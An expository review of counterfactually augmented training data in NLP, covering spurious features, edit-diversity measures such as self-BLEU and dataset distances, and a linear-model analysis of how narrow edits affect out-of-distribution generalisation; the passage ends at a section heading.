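# Counterfactual diversity and out-of-distribution generalisation

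## Counterfactual training examples and what they are meant to fix

In natural language processing, a counterfactual example is a labelled text that someone has edited, usually by changing a few words, so that its correct label changes. For example, an edit might turn a negative film review into a positive one, or change a statement so that it no longer follows from another. The original text is called the seed example. Researchers add counterfactual examples to training sets because models often rely on features that correlate with the label only by accident, and a pair of nearly identical texts with opposite labels should show which words determine the label. A model that has learned to use those words should perform better on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. Results have been mixed, and one common explanation is that the edits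 are too similar to each other.

*iFlip* (2026), which presents a method for producing counterfactuals, starts from an original training set $\{(x_i, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$ and defines the counterfactually augmented data as $\{(x_i, y_i), (\tilde{x}_i, \hat{y}_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$, where $\tilde{x}_i$ is the edited version of the text $x_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ is its new label. The model trained on the augmented data is the task model. If another model edits the texts instead of a person, that model is the generator.

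### How a classifier scores well for the wrong reasons

Researchers usually test a classifier on examples held out from the dataset that supplied its training data. A feature that predicts the label by accident in the training examples will also predict it in the held-out examples, so a classifier that relies on it still scores high. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) distinguishes robust features, which keep the same relation to the label when the distribution changes, from spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. The training set alone doesn't show which features are robust, because both kinds help to predict the label there.

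Sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive or a negative opinion, provides a simple example. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, trained a linear classifier on IMDb film reviews and examined the words it weighted most heavily. "Horror" counted towards a negative verdict and "romantic" towards a positive one. Presumably the reviewers disliked many horror films. But a horror film can be good, and a classifier that marks reviews down for naming the genre will make mistakes when reviewers like the genre better. The classifier scored 80.0% on ordinary held-back reviews, but 51.0% on reviews that people had edited to reverse the opinion, about the same as guessing.

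The other standard case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. Two datasets dominate work on this task. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, which has 570,000 sentence pairs that people wrote around image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, which has 433,000 pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English.

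McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI were using a shortcut, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The shortcut works for the premise "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and the hypothesis "Tourists helped the lawyer", but fails for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The MNLI training set contains 2,158 examples that fit the shortcut and only 261 that break it, so a model loses little by adopting it. To test whether models had, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs made from templates. In half of them, the shortcut (or one of two narrower versions of it) gives the wrong answer. BERT, then among the strongest language models, scored about 84% on MNLI but 0% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, as in the second example.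 The questions are answerable, since linguists who had never come across HANS scored 97% on a sample of it.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) traced such shortcuts in SNLI to the habits of the crowdworkers who wrote its hypotheses. A simple text classifier given only the hypotheses, without the premises, got 67% of the labels right, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. When asked for a contradiction, workers often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that the people in the picture were sleeping. Crowdworkers also write many of the counterfactual examples meant to fix this problem, and they have no obvious reason to drop their habits when the task changes from writing to editing.

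Most of this evidence comes from models that are now old, but the benchmarks are no less prone to shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on inputs damaged by, for instance, deleting every noun or shuffling the words. The models kept much of their accuracy on text that should no longer support an answer, except for one that reasons before answering. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no link between this result and prior exposure to the test items, and attribute it to shortcuts in the datasets.

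### Editing reviews and sentence pairs

Kaushik and colleagues proposed breaking the accidental correlations by hand. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked them to edit IMDb reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed one of the "worst ever scenes" in a sports film to one of the "wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put scare quotes around the praise, or added "supposed to be" before "fantastic".

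The last instruction is the key one. If a worker changes "dull" to "gripping" in a negative review that calls a film "a dull horror story", the word "horror" now occurs once in a negative text and once in a positive one. If workers revise every review in the set this way, "horror" becomes equally common under both labels and stops predicting the label, while "dull" and "gripping" predict it very well. The method doesn't require a list of spurious words beforehand.

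The researchers sampled 2,500 reviews, showed each to two workers and kept one revision per review. After rejections they had 1,707 edited reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing. For natural language inference they sampled 2,500 pairs from SNLI. Some workers rewrote only the hypothesis and others only the premise. Each wrote one version for each of the two labels the original pair did not have, so every pair yielded four counterfactuals. A separate group of workers checked the new labels, which left 6,664 edited pairs for training, 800 for validation and 1,600 for testing. Each edit took four or five minutes, and the researchers paid workers $10,778 over the whole study.

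The method was attractive because of its effect on reviews of other things. Kaushik and colleagues compared task models trained on about 3,400 original reviews with task models trained on the same amount of data, made up of 1,700 originals and their 1,700 counterfactuals. They tested both on Amazon product reviews, Twitter posts and Yelp reviews. The percentages below are accuracies, with the original-only model first and the augmented one second. The first two columns are for classifiers that work from word frequencies, the next two are for recurrent neural networks, and the last is for BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text.

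| Test data | SVM | Naive Bayes | Bi-LSTM | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 → 77.1 | 66.9 → 82.6 | 65.9 → 82.7 | 79.1 → 78.4 | 80.0 → 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 → 66.5 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 79.3 → 82.9 |
| Yelp | 81.8 → 87.6 | 77.5 → 89.6 | 78.0 → 86.2 | 82.0 → 87.2 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

Training on the counterfactuals gave better results in fourteen of the fifteen comparisons. The weaker models gained the most. BERT gained less, between 3.6 and 5.1 points, but that is still a good improvement for 1,700 edits.

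The evidence for natural language inference was weaker. With about 8,300 training pairs in each case, adding counterfactuals raised BERT's accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with an edited premise and from 66.1% to 69.6% on pairs with an edited hypothesis. On ordinary SNLI pairs, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. But the edited test pairs came from the same pool of workers as the edited training pairs, under the same instructions, so a model could do better on them by learning how these workers edit. In the sentiment experiments, models trained only on edited reviews did badly on the originals (58.3% accuracy for the linear classifier), which suggests that edited text has its own quirks. Kaushik and colleagues reported no inference test on pairs from another source, so the early case for better out-of-distribution generalisation rested on the sentiment experiments.

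### Other kinds of edit, and edits used for testing

Ordinary data augmentation alters the wording of a training example and keeps its label. *Easy data augmentation*, a well-known recipe by Wei and Zou that *CIEGAD* (2025) cites as a representative method, relies on such surface-level changes. An example altered this way is evidence that the changed words do not affect the label, whereas a counterfactual is evidence that they do. *CoCoGEC* (2026), a work on grammatical error correction, uses "counterfactual data augmentation" both for edits that preserve the label and for edits that change it. Here the term covers only edits that change the correct label.

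The new label must also be correct. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual as the text $c$ closest to the original $x$ for which a trained model $f$ gives $f(c) = y'$, where $y'$ differs from the model's original prediction. That definition works for explaining a model's decisions, but it can mislead in training because a model may change its prediction when the correct label has not changed. If someone swaps "horror" for "romantic" and the classifier switches to "positive", the result is a counterfactual in the survey's sense, but labelling it "positive" in a training set would reinforce the error that the training is supposed to remove.

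Researchers also use label-flipping edits as tests. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, usually the dataset's creators, to edit test examples slightly, typically in ways that change the correct answer. The edited versions of one test example form a contrast set. Across ten datasets, models at the time did worse on the edited examples than on the originals. BERT's accuracy on IMDb reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, whereas people scored about 94% on both versions. Adversarial examples differ in that the edit changes the model's answer but not the correct one.

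A set of edits can be a good test but poor training material. If a model fails on a contrast set that changes only numbers, the failure shows that it mishandles numbers, even though the set is narrow. Passing would prove little, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. Training on edits this narrow may produce a model that attends to numbers and not much else.

### Question answering

Besides sentiment and inference, much of the research on diversity uses extractive question answering, in which the model must pick out the part of a passage that answers a question. The answer serves as the label. In an example from Gardner and colleagues, a secret agent, Matt Helm, must stop the sinister Tung-Tze, "armed with spy gadgets". A reader asked who has the gadgets would say Helm. Inserting "even though he is" before "armed" changes the answer to Tung-Tze.

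The usual training set is SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which has more than 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia articles, each answered by a segment of the passage. Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) pairs real Google search queries with Wikipedia pages on which annotators marked the answers, and has 307,373 training examples. A task model trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions does the same task on questions from a different source, which is what out-of-distribution testing means here. BoolQ (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) also consists of questions that people asked unprompted, but they are yes/no questions about a passage, so the model chooses a label instead of extracting a span.

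### The argument from narrow edits

The mixed record calls for an explanation, and the one at issue runs roughly as follows.

1. A task model trained on counterfactually augmented data learns to use the features that the edits change, and may neglect robust features that the edits leave alone.
2. The edits in real datasets change only a few of the robust features.
3. A generator fine-tuned on a fixed dataset can produce only the range of edits found in that dataset, so replacing people with such a generator keeps the range narrow.
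4. Therefore a lack of diversity in the edits limits how well task models generalise to out-of-distribution data.

Joshi and He supply the first two premises. In their example, a picture caption describes two children eating pizza. A worker changes the hypothesis that the children "are eating something" to "are drinking something", which turns entailment into contradiction. A simple word-based classifier trained only on this pair would put all its weight on the verbs. It would then miss the contradiction when another worker changes "two children" to "three children", although the number determines the label just as the verb did. The arithmetic is the same as in the "horror" example, but the result here is unwelcome, because an unedited word loses its connection with the label whether or not that connection was spurious. On the second premise, Joshi and He think workers who must make minimal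 edits probably fall back on simple patterns.

The third premise comes from Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023), in *CATfOOD*. They state it in passing about an earlier system, whose question generator had been fine-tuned on Natural Questions, to explain why they prompt large general-purpose models instead. It applies only to machine-written counterfactuals, so the case against narrow human edits would stand even if it were false.

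The argument works only if "diversity" means the same thing at every step, and the literature measures it in several ways. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that labels in out-of-distribution data often depend on the features that the editors left unchanged. If a robust feature seldom decides the label in the test data, neglecting it does not hurt a task model's performance there.

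## What diversity means and how it is measured

Researchers have used the word "diversity" for at least five properties of counterfactually augmented data:

- Distance from the seed is how far a counterfactual differs, in wording or meaning, from the example it came from.
- Spread is how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another.
- Type coverage is how many perturbation types (classes of edit, such as negation or a changed number) a dataset contains, and how evenly they occur.
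- Coverage of robust features is how many of the features that determine the correct label, in the training data and elsewhere, the edits change.
- Variety of the seed examples is how much the original texts differ from one another before anyone edits them.

A dataset can have a lot of one kind of diversity and none of another. If a generator replaces every negative review with the same positive paragraph, each counterfactual is far from its seed, and the seeds may vary a great deal, but the counterfactuals have no spread.

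### Which texts the measures compare

Wang and colleagues, in their survey, give separate formulas for distance from the seed and for spread. If $x_i$ is a seed example, $c_i$ is its counterfactual and there are $N$ such pairs, the average distance from the seed is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} dist(x_i, c_i).$$

If a generator returns $K$ counterfactuals for a single seed, their spread is the average distance over all pairs of counterfactuals:

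$$\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} dist(c_i, c_j).$$

Both formulas can use the same function $dist$, so which property a score measures depends on which texts the researchers compared, not on the score's name.

The simplest choice for $dist$ is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Researchers count edits to either characters or words, and usually divide the count by the length of the text. A related measure, tree edit distance, counts changes to the sentence's grammatical structure instead of its words.

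Neither measure captures meaning, since two sentences can be paraphrases and share hardly any words. Some researchers therefore use SBERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and take the cosine similarity of the two sentences' vectors $u$ and $v$, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \lVert v \rVert}$. Sentences on the same subject get similar vectors, which is a drawback for counterfactuals. Inserting "not" can reverse the label without changing the subject, so the vector may barely change.

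Sachdeva and colleagues also adapted a measure from research on uncertainty in language models. They gave each seed question and its counterfactual to a model trained for natural language inference and computed the probability that each entails the other. A low value should mean that the two differ in meaning. For reference, they applied all their measures to random pairs of SQuAD questions, which should have almost nothing in common. As expected, the random pairs were the furthest apart on word overlap, Levenshtein distance and SBERT similarity. But they scored 0.54 on two-way entailment, higher than six of the seven sets of counterfactuals. This is a poor result for the measure, because it makes unrelated questions look closer in meaning than most questions and their own counterfactuals. One likely cause is that a question asserts nothing, so it isn't clear what it would mean for one question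 to entail another.

### Self-BLEU

The most common diversity score in this literature is self-BLEU. It builds on BLEU, a score for machine translation that compares a candidate text with one or more reference texts. Let $p_n$ be the share of the candidate's $n$-grams (sequences of $n$ consecutive words) that also occur in the references. The usual version is

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4},$$

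where $BP$ is a penalty for candidates shorter than the references. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a platform for comparing text generators, turned BLEU into a measure of spread. They scored each generated sentence $s$ against all the other sentences in the generated set $S$ and took the average:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \text{BLEU}(s,\; S \setminus \{s\}).$$

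A high value means the sentences repeat each other, so a lower value indicates more diversity. Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect mode collapse, in which a generator keeps producing one sentence or a few very similar ones. The formula does not include a seed.

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) used this definition in *Polyjuice*, which presents a general-purpose generator of counterfactuals. They sampled five counterfactuals per seed, computed self-BLEU within each set of five, and measured closeness to the seed separately. Their results show that more diverse sets can also be closer to their seeds. Of two general language models used for comparison, T5 produced more diverse sets than GPT-2 (self-BLEU of 0.12 against 0.18), but its sentences stayed closer to the seeds in structure (tree edit distance of 3.50 against 6.35).

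Later papers use the name self-BLEU for a different calculation. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), which retrieves related text to guide the edits, reports self-BLEU "between edited counterfactual and the original text". Sachdeva and colleagues also compare each question with its counterfactual, and cite Wu and colleagues for the approach. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022), another system that prompts a large language model for counterfactuals, cites Wu and colleagues too, but describes the score only as the diversity of the generated examples, which could mean either calculation.

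A BLEU score between a counterfactual and its seed measures distance from the seed, not whether the counterfactuals resemble one another. Dixit and colleagues also report the Levenshtein distance from the seed, and argue that a good set of counterfactuals balances the two scores. Wu and colleagues faced a real trade-off, because they used self-BLEU to measure spread among the counterfactuals and Levenshtein distance to measure closeness to the seed. But if both scores compare the counterfactual with its seed, they measure nearly the same thing in opposite directions, and there is little to balance. Dixit and colleagues' results fit this reading. Across the four sets of IMDb counterfactuals they score, the lower a set's self-BLEU, the higher its Levenshtein distance. The most "diverse" set, with a self-BLEU of 0.002, consists of retrieved text that nobody had edited to fit the seed.

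When a diversity score compares counterfactuals with their seeds, a reported rise in accuracy with diversity is a finding about distance from the seed. It may still be a good finding, but it isn't evidence about spread or the range of edits.

The original version of self-BLEU also has weaknesses. Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah (2019) object that it ignores the quality of the texts, so a generator that strings words together at random would do very well. *Texygen* leaves unclear how many sentences to include, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out. Larger sets tend to score as less diverse, because each additional reference gives an $n$-gram another chance to match. The computation grows with the square of the number of texts, which *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) describes as prohibitive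 for large collections. The survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) cites work that found self-BLEU weak at detecting mode collapse, which is what Zhu and colleagues designed it to do.

### Counting n-grams

A cruder method is to count the different $n$-grams in a dataset. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports these counts for the inference data that Kaushik and colleagues collected. The 1,700 seed pairs contain 21,500 different four-word sequences, and adding the 6,600 edited pairs brings the total to 42,500. An ordinary SNLI sample of the same total size, about 8,300 pairs, contains 60,200.

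Based on these totals, each edited pair adds about 3.2 new four-word sequences to the dataset. If the seeds are typical of SNLI, each additional ordinary pair would have added about 5.9. This gap is expected because an edited pair repeats most of its seed.

However, the count mixes the variety of the seed examples with the edits made to them. When augmented and ordinary datasets are the same size, the augmented one has 1,700 seeds and the ordinary one has 8,300, so much of the difference comes from the variety of the seeds rather than the edits. Joshi and He argue that a larger set of unedited examples shows a model more robust features. Spending a fixed budget on counterfactuals leaves less for new seeds, and the edits must make up for that loss before they bring any benefit.

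Raw counts also rise with text length. Wang and colleagues list a variant, Distinct-$n$, that partly corrects for this by dividing the number of different $n$-grams by the total number.

### Comparing whole datasets

Chen and colleagues wanted a score that reflects more than wording, and chose the optimal transport dataset distance, which Alvarez-Melis and Fusi had introduced in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020). The idea is to treat one dataset as piles of earth and the other as holes, and to find the cheapest way to fill the holes. For datasets with $n$ and $m$ labelled examples, *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) writes it as

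$$\text{OTDD}(D_1, D_2) = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \gamma_{ij}\; d\big((x_i, y_i), (x'_j, y'_j)\big).$$

Here $\gamma_{ij}$ is the amount of weight that moves from example $i$ to example $j$. Each example in the first dataset sends out a total of $1/n$, and each example in the second receives $1/m$. The cost $d$ combines a distance between the texts with a distance between the labels:

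$$d^p\big((x,y),(x',y')\big) = d_X^p(x,x') + d_Y^p(y,y').$$

Labels such as "entailment" and "contradiction" are only names, so Alvarez-Melis and Fusi represent each label by the collection of examples that carry it. The label term $d_Y$ is the transport distance between two labels' collections, so it can be computed even if the datasets have no labels in common. To save computation, they can treat each collection as a Gaussian distribution, for which the distance has a closed formula. This approximation can underestimate the true distance but never overestimates it. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) repeats their advice to check how realistic the Gaussian assumption is before relying on the result.

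Chen and colleagues compute the distance between the original examples and the new ones, and interpret a larger distance as more diverse information. But this again measures distance from the seed, for whole datasets instead of single pairs. If every edit moved its seed the same long distance in the same direction, the datasets would be far apart, but the counterfactuals would be exactly as spread out as the seeds.

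### Sorting edits into types

Type coverage requires a list of types and a way to assign edits to them. Wu and colleagues wrote rules that use parts of speech and the dependency tree, a diagram of which words depend on which. If a negation modifier changes, for example, the rules label the edit "negation". Joshi and He used six of these types to sort two collections of human edits, one of SNLI pairs and one of BoolQ questions.

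| Type | What the edit does | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Adds, removes or changes a negation | 200 | 683 |
| Quantifier | Changes a number word | 344 | 414 |
| Lexical | Swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Insert | Only adds words | 1,462 | 536 |
| Delete | Only removes words | 562 | 44 |
| Resemantic | Replaces a short phrase and keeps the rest of the structure | 2,760 | 1,866 |

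Papers generally report such counts as they are. A formula that ecologists use for species, $\exp(-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k)$, combines the number of types and their evenness in a single figure, where $q_k$ is the share of edits of type $k$. It equals six if all six types are equally common and one if every edit has the same type. The SNLI edits score 4.4 and the BoolQ edits 4.3. Both values are fairly high for data that Joshi and He consider too narrow. Either the edits are more varied than they think or, more plausibly, six broad types are too coarse to show the narrowness.

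Type counts have other limitations. When an edit makes several changes at once, the rules label only the one that alters the meaning most, so turning "great for kids" into "not great for children" counts as negation and the noun swap isn't counted. Joshi and He note that "resemantic" is so broad that it overlaps with "lexical". Some edits also fit no type. When Dixit and colleagues ran the detector on their own MNLI counterfactuals, it left about half unclassified. Those might be valuable new kinds of edit or just messy ones, and type counts can't distinguish the two.

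### One seed and two sets of edits

This example shows how much the measures can disagree. The premise is "Two children are eating pizza in the kitchen", and the seed hypothesis is "Two children are eating in the kitchen", which the premise entails. Each edit below makes the hypothesis contradict the premise.

Set A applies one long rewrite four times, with a different last word each time:

- Nobody has been in the kitchen all day because of smoke.
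- Nobody has been in the kitchen all day because of repairs.
- Nobody has been in the kitchen all day because of mice.
- Nobody has been in the kitchen all day because of flooding.

Set B changes one word at a time, altering the verb, the number, the negation and the place:

- Two children are sleeping in the kitchen.
- Three children are eating in the kitchen.
- Two children are not eating in the kitchen.
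- Two children are eating in the garden.

An editor can turn the seed into a sentence in set A with nine word edits, by keeping "in the kitchen", replacing the four words before it with three others (three substitutions and one deletion) and adding five words at the end. Every sentence in set B is one word edit from the seed.

The share of matching two-word sequences, or bigrams, is a simple stand-in for BLEU. Each sentence in set A has ten bigrams and shares two of them with the seed ("in the" and "the kitchen"), or 20%. The four sentences in set B share 4 of 6, 5 of 6, 5 of 7 and 5 of 6, an average of 76%. Zhu and colleagues intended each sentence to be compared with the others in its own set. By that comparison, each sentence in set A shares nine of its ten bigrams, or 90%, because only the last one is new. The average for set B is again 76%.

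| Score | Set A | Set B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits from the seed | 9 | 1 | A |
| Bigrams shared with the seed | 20% | 76% | A |
| Bigrams shared with the rest of the set | 90% | 76% | B |
| Word edits between two members of the set | 1 | 2 | B |
| Different bigrams in the set | 13 | 12 | A |
| Different bigrams divided by all bigrams | 0.33 | 0.48 | B |
| Perturbation types | 1 | 3 | B |

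Set A is well ahead on both comparisons with the seed, although it contains only one idea. The bigram ranking reverses when the reference is the rest of the set instead of the seed, and the two uses of self-BLEU differ in the same way. Set A also has a slightly higher raw bigram count, but only because its sentences are longer.

Set B has three types rather than four because the rules label both the new verb and the new place "lexical". It still has more types than set A, whose four sentences are all the same wholesale rewrite.

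Set B is also better training data, at least in principle, because a task model can learn from it to use the action, the number, the negation and the place. A model trained on set A could instead learn that hypotheses containing "nobody" are contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues found this pattern in SNLI, where it came from how crowdworkers wrote contradictions. The model could also learn that long hypotheses are contradictions, since the edits in set A have eleven words and the seed has seven.

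### Diversity and minimal editing

A counterfactual is useful because it changes little, so the few changed words must explain the new label. If diversity means distance from the seed, minimal editing keeps it low by definition, and any compromise between the two is a choice of how much to edit.

Spread is different because minimal editing limits it but leaves room for some. If every counterfactual lies within a distance $r$ of the seed, any two lie within $2r$ of each other, by the triangle inequality. Set B reaches that limit, since each sentence is one edit from the seed and any two are two edits apart. Set B also shows that type coverage need not conflict with minimal editing. Wu and colleagues can consistently ask for counterfactuals that are both close to the original and diverse, because by "diverse" they mean a variety of relationships between the original and the edit.

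In practice the two aims still conflict. An editor who takes the demand for minimal edits literally will tend to insert "not", a small change that works for a great many sentences. Changing other features, such as reversing the order of two events or turning sincere praise into irony, may require rewriting most of a sentence, which a strict limit on length would rule out. But dropping the limit brings back the problem with set A, where so much changes at once that the pair no longer shows which words matter. A sensible rule would be to make the smallest edit that changes a chosen feature, and to choose a different feature each time, though this requires a list of features.

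### Coverage of robust features

The argument that narrow edits limit generalisation concerns features that the edits leave alone. Distance from the seed, spread and type coverage matter to it only as far as they indicate which robust features the edits change. Let $R$ be the set of robust features that decide labels in the out-of-distribution data, and let $E$ be the set of features that the edits change. Then the quantity that the argument needs is

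$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|E \cap R|}{|R|},$$

ideally with more weight on features that decide more labels. Nobody can calculate this for real text, because nobody has the list $R$. Checking that a feature is robust would require data from every distribution of interest. Joshi and He also concede that robust features in language are hard to define in the first place, since they usually correspond to what the text means, and that an edit can only change a feature by changing words, which may introduce accidental patterns of its own.

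Research on images has the same difficulty, but researchers can build image datasets in which the answer is known. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) generated pictures of handwritten digits from variables they had chosen, such as thickness and colour, so they could check their counterfactual pictures against the true distribution of those variables. They write that this check is impossible with real medical scans.

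So researchers use perturbation types as a proxy for features, which can fail in both directions. Changing "eating" to "sleeping", "kitchen" to "garden" and "children" to "dogs" alters three features, but all three edits are lexical. "Are not eating", "are sleeping" and "are lying fast asleep" would probably count as three types (negation, lexical and resemantic), but they all change only what the children are doing. A type describes how a sentence was edited, but the argument depends on which features the edit changed. Joshi and He approach the question indirectly, by training a task model on edits of one type and testing it on edits of another. If the model does worse on the other type than a model trained without counterfactuals, it has probably failed to learn a feature that it could otherwise have learned.

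## Why a model may ignore features that the edits leave alone

The argument from narrow edits starts with the claim that a task model learns the features that the edits change and may ignore the rest. Joshi and He derive this claim from a small mathematical model in which the weight of every feature can be calculated exactly. Real text is much messier, but the calculation shows which assumptions make the task model ignore features, so each one can be checked.

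### The linear model

Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and a list of numerical features. Some are robust ($x_r$) and some are spurious ($x_s$). Given the label, both follow normal distributions:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I).$$

Each feature varies around an average whose sign depends on the label. In film reviews, a robust feature might be the strength of the praise, and a spurious one might be how much the text sounds like a romance. The robust feature's average $\mu_r$ stays the same in the test data, but the spurious feature's average $\mu_s$ may change.

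The task model predicts the label as a weighted sum $w^\top x$. Its weights minimise the average squared error over an unlimited supply of training examples, so they solve the least-squares equation

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[xy].$$

If every feature has unit variance and $\mu = (\mu_r, \mu_s)$, then $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I + \mu\mu^\top$ and $\mathbb{E}[xy] = \mu$, and the solution is

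$$\hat{w} = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lVert\mu\rVert^2}.$$

Each feature gets a weight in proportion to its average, whether it is robust or spurious. The robust model, the one we want, applies the same formula to the robust features alone: $w_{\text{inv}} = \left(\mu_r / (1 + \lVert\mu_r\rVert^2),\ 0\right)$.

Joshi and He represent an edit as a vector added to the example. The ideal edit makes the example typical of the opposite label, so it moves the robust features from around $y\mu_r$ to around $-y\mu_r$, a displacement of $-2y\mu_r$, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Suppose half the training set consists of originals and half of their counterfactuals. The positive originals have spurious features around $\mu_s$, while the positive counterfactuals were negative before the edit, so theirs are around $-\mu_s$. As in the "horror" example, these means cancel, so the spurious features no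 longer correlate with the label or with the robust features, and least squares returns exactly $w_{\text{inv}}$.

But an editor may change only some of the robust features. Call these $x_e$, with average $\mu_e$, and call the unedited robust features $x_u$, with average $\mu_u$. The averages among positive examples are then:

| Positive examples | Edited robust features | Unedited robust features | Spurious features |
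|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | $\mu_e$ | $\mu_u$ | $\mu_s$ |
| Counterfactuals | $\mu_e$ | $-\mu_u$ | $-\mu_s$ |
| Both together | $\mu_e$ | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns have the same pattern. Nothing in the augmented data separates a robust feature that the editor left alone from a spurious one, and least squares gives both a weight of zero:

$$\hat{w}_{\text{inc}} = \left(\frac{\mu_e}{1 + \lVert\mu_e\rVert^2},\ 0,\ 0\right).$$

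### How narrow is too narrow

Incomplete edits therefore do some good, by removing the spurious features, and some harm, by removing robust ones. Proposition 1 in Joshi and He's paper compares the two effects. It measures a model's error as the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the robust model:

$$\ell(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[(w_{\text{inv}}^\top x - w^\top x)^2\right].$$

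Suppose the spurious features in the test data are unrelated to the label, and $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$. Then $a = \lVert\mu_e\rVert^2$ is the share of the robust signal that the edits cover, and $1-a$ is the share they miss.

Without augmentation, the model gives weight $\mu_r/3$ to the robust features and $\mu_s/3$ to the spurious ones, while the robust model gives $\mu_r/2$ and zero. Writing $R = \mu_r^\top x_r$ and $S = \mu_s^\top x_s$, the two predictions differ by $R/6 - S/3$. Since $\mathbb{E}[R^2] = 2$, $\mathbb{E}[S^2] = 1$ and the two are uncorrelated, the error is

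$$\frac{2}{36} + \frac{1}{9} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

With incomplete edits, let $U = \mu_e^\top x_e$. The predictions differ by $R/2 - U/(1+a)$. Here $\mathbb{E}[U^2] = a + a^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[RU] = (a + a^2) + a(1-a) = 2a$, so

$$\ell(\hat{w}_{\text{inc}}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{a}{1+a} - \frac{2a}{1+a} = \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

If the edits cover a quarter of the robust signal ($a = 0.25$), the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without any counterfactuals. At $a = 0.5$ the two errors are equal, and at $a = 0.8$ the error with counterfactuals falls to 0.056. Used as classifiers, the robust model would get 84% of the labels right and the model trained without counterfactuals 76%. A model trained on the counterfactuals would get 69%, 76% and 81% right at $a = 0.25$, $0.5$ and $0.8$.

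Joshi and He place the threshold at $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, about 0.77, instead of 0.5, because their appendix sets the average product of the edited and the unedited features to zero. They assume that these features are independent given the label, but both still vary with the label, so the average product is $\mu_u\mu_e^\top$. (The same appendix includes this term when it computes $\mathbb{E}[x_r x_r^\top]$.) Restoring it adds the $a(1-a)$ in the calculation above and moves the threshold to 0.5. Narrow enough edits still do more harm than good, as the paper concludes, but the edits don't have to be as complete as it states. Between 0.5 and 0.77, counterfactuals help, although Proposition 1 predicts harm.

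The threshold also depends on the strength of the spurious features, $s = \lVert\mu_s\rVert^2$. The same calculation gives a threshold of $a = 1/(1+s)$. If $s = 4$, so that the shortcut is much stronger than the robust signal, edits are an improvement when they cover more than a fifth of the signal. If $s = 1/4$, they must cover more than four fifths.

The effect of counterfactuals also depends on how the test data differ from the training data. So far, the spurious features have only become uninformative. If their relation to the label reverses instead, the error of the model trained without counterfactuals rises from 1/6 to 7/18. The error of the model trained with them stays the same, because it doesn't use the spurious features. The threshold drops to $a = 1/8$. The same narrow set of edits could therefore look very useful on a reversed test and harmful on a milder one. Researchers do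 run reversed tests. For example, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes language models on data with a shortcut of adjustable strength, then reverses the shortcut at test time.

### Myopia, and what unedited data do about it

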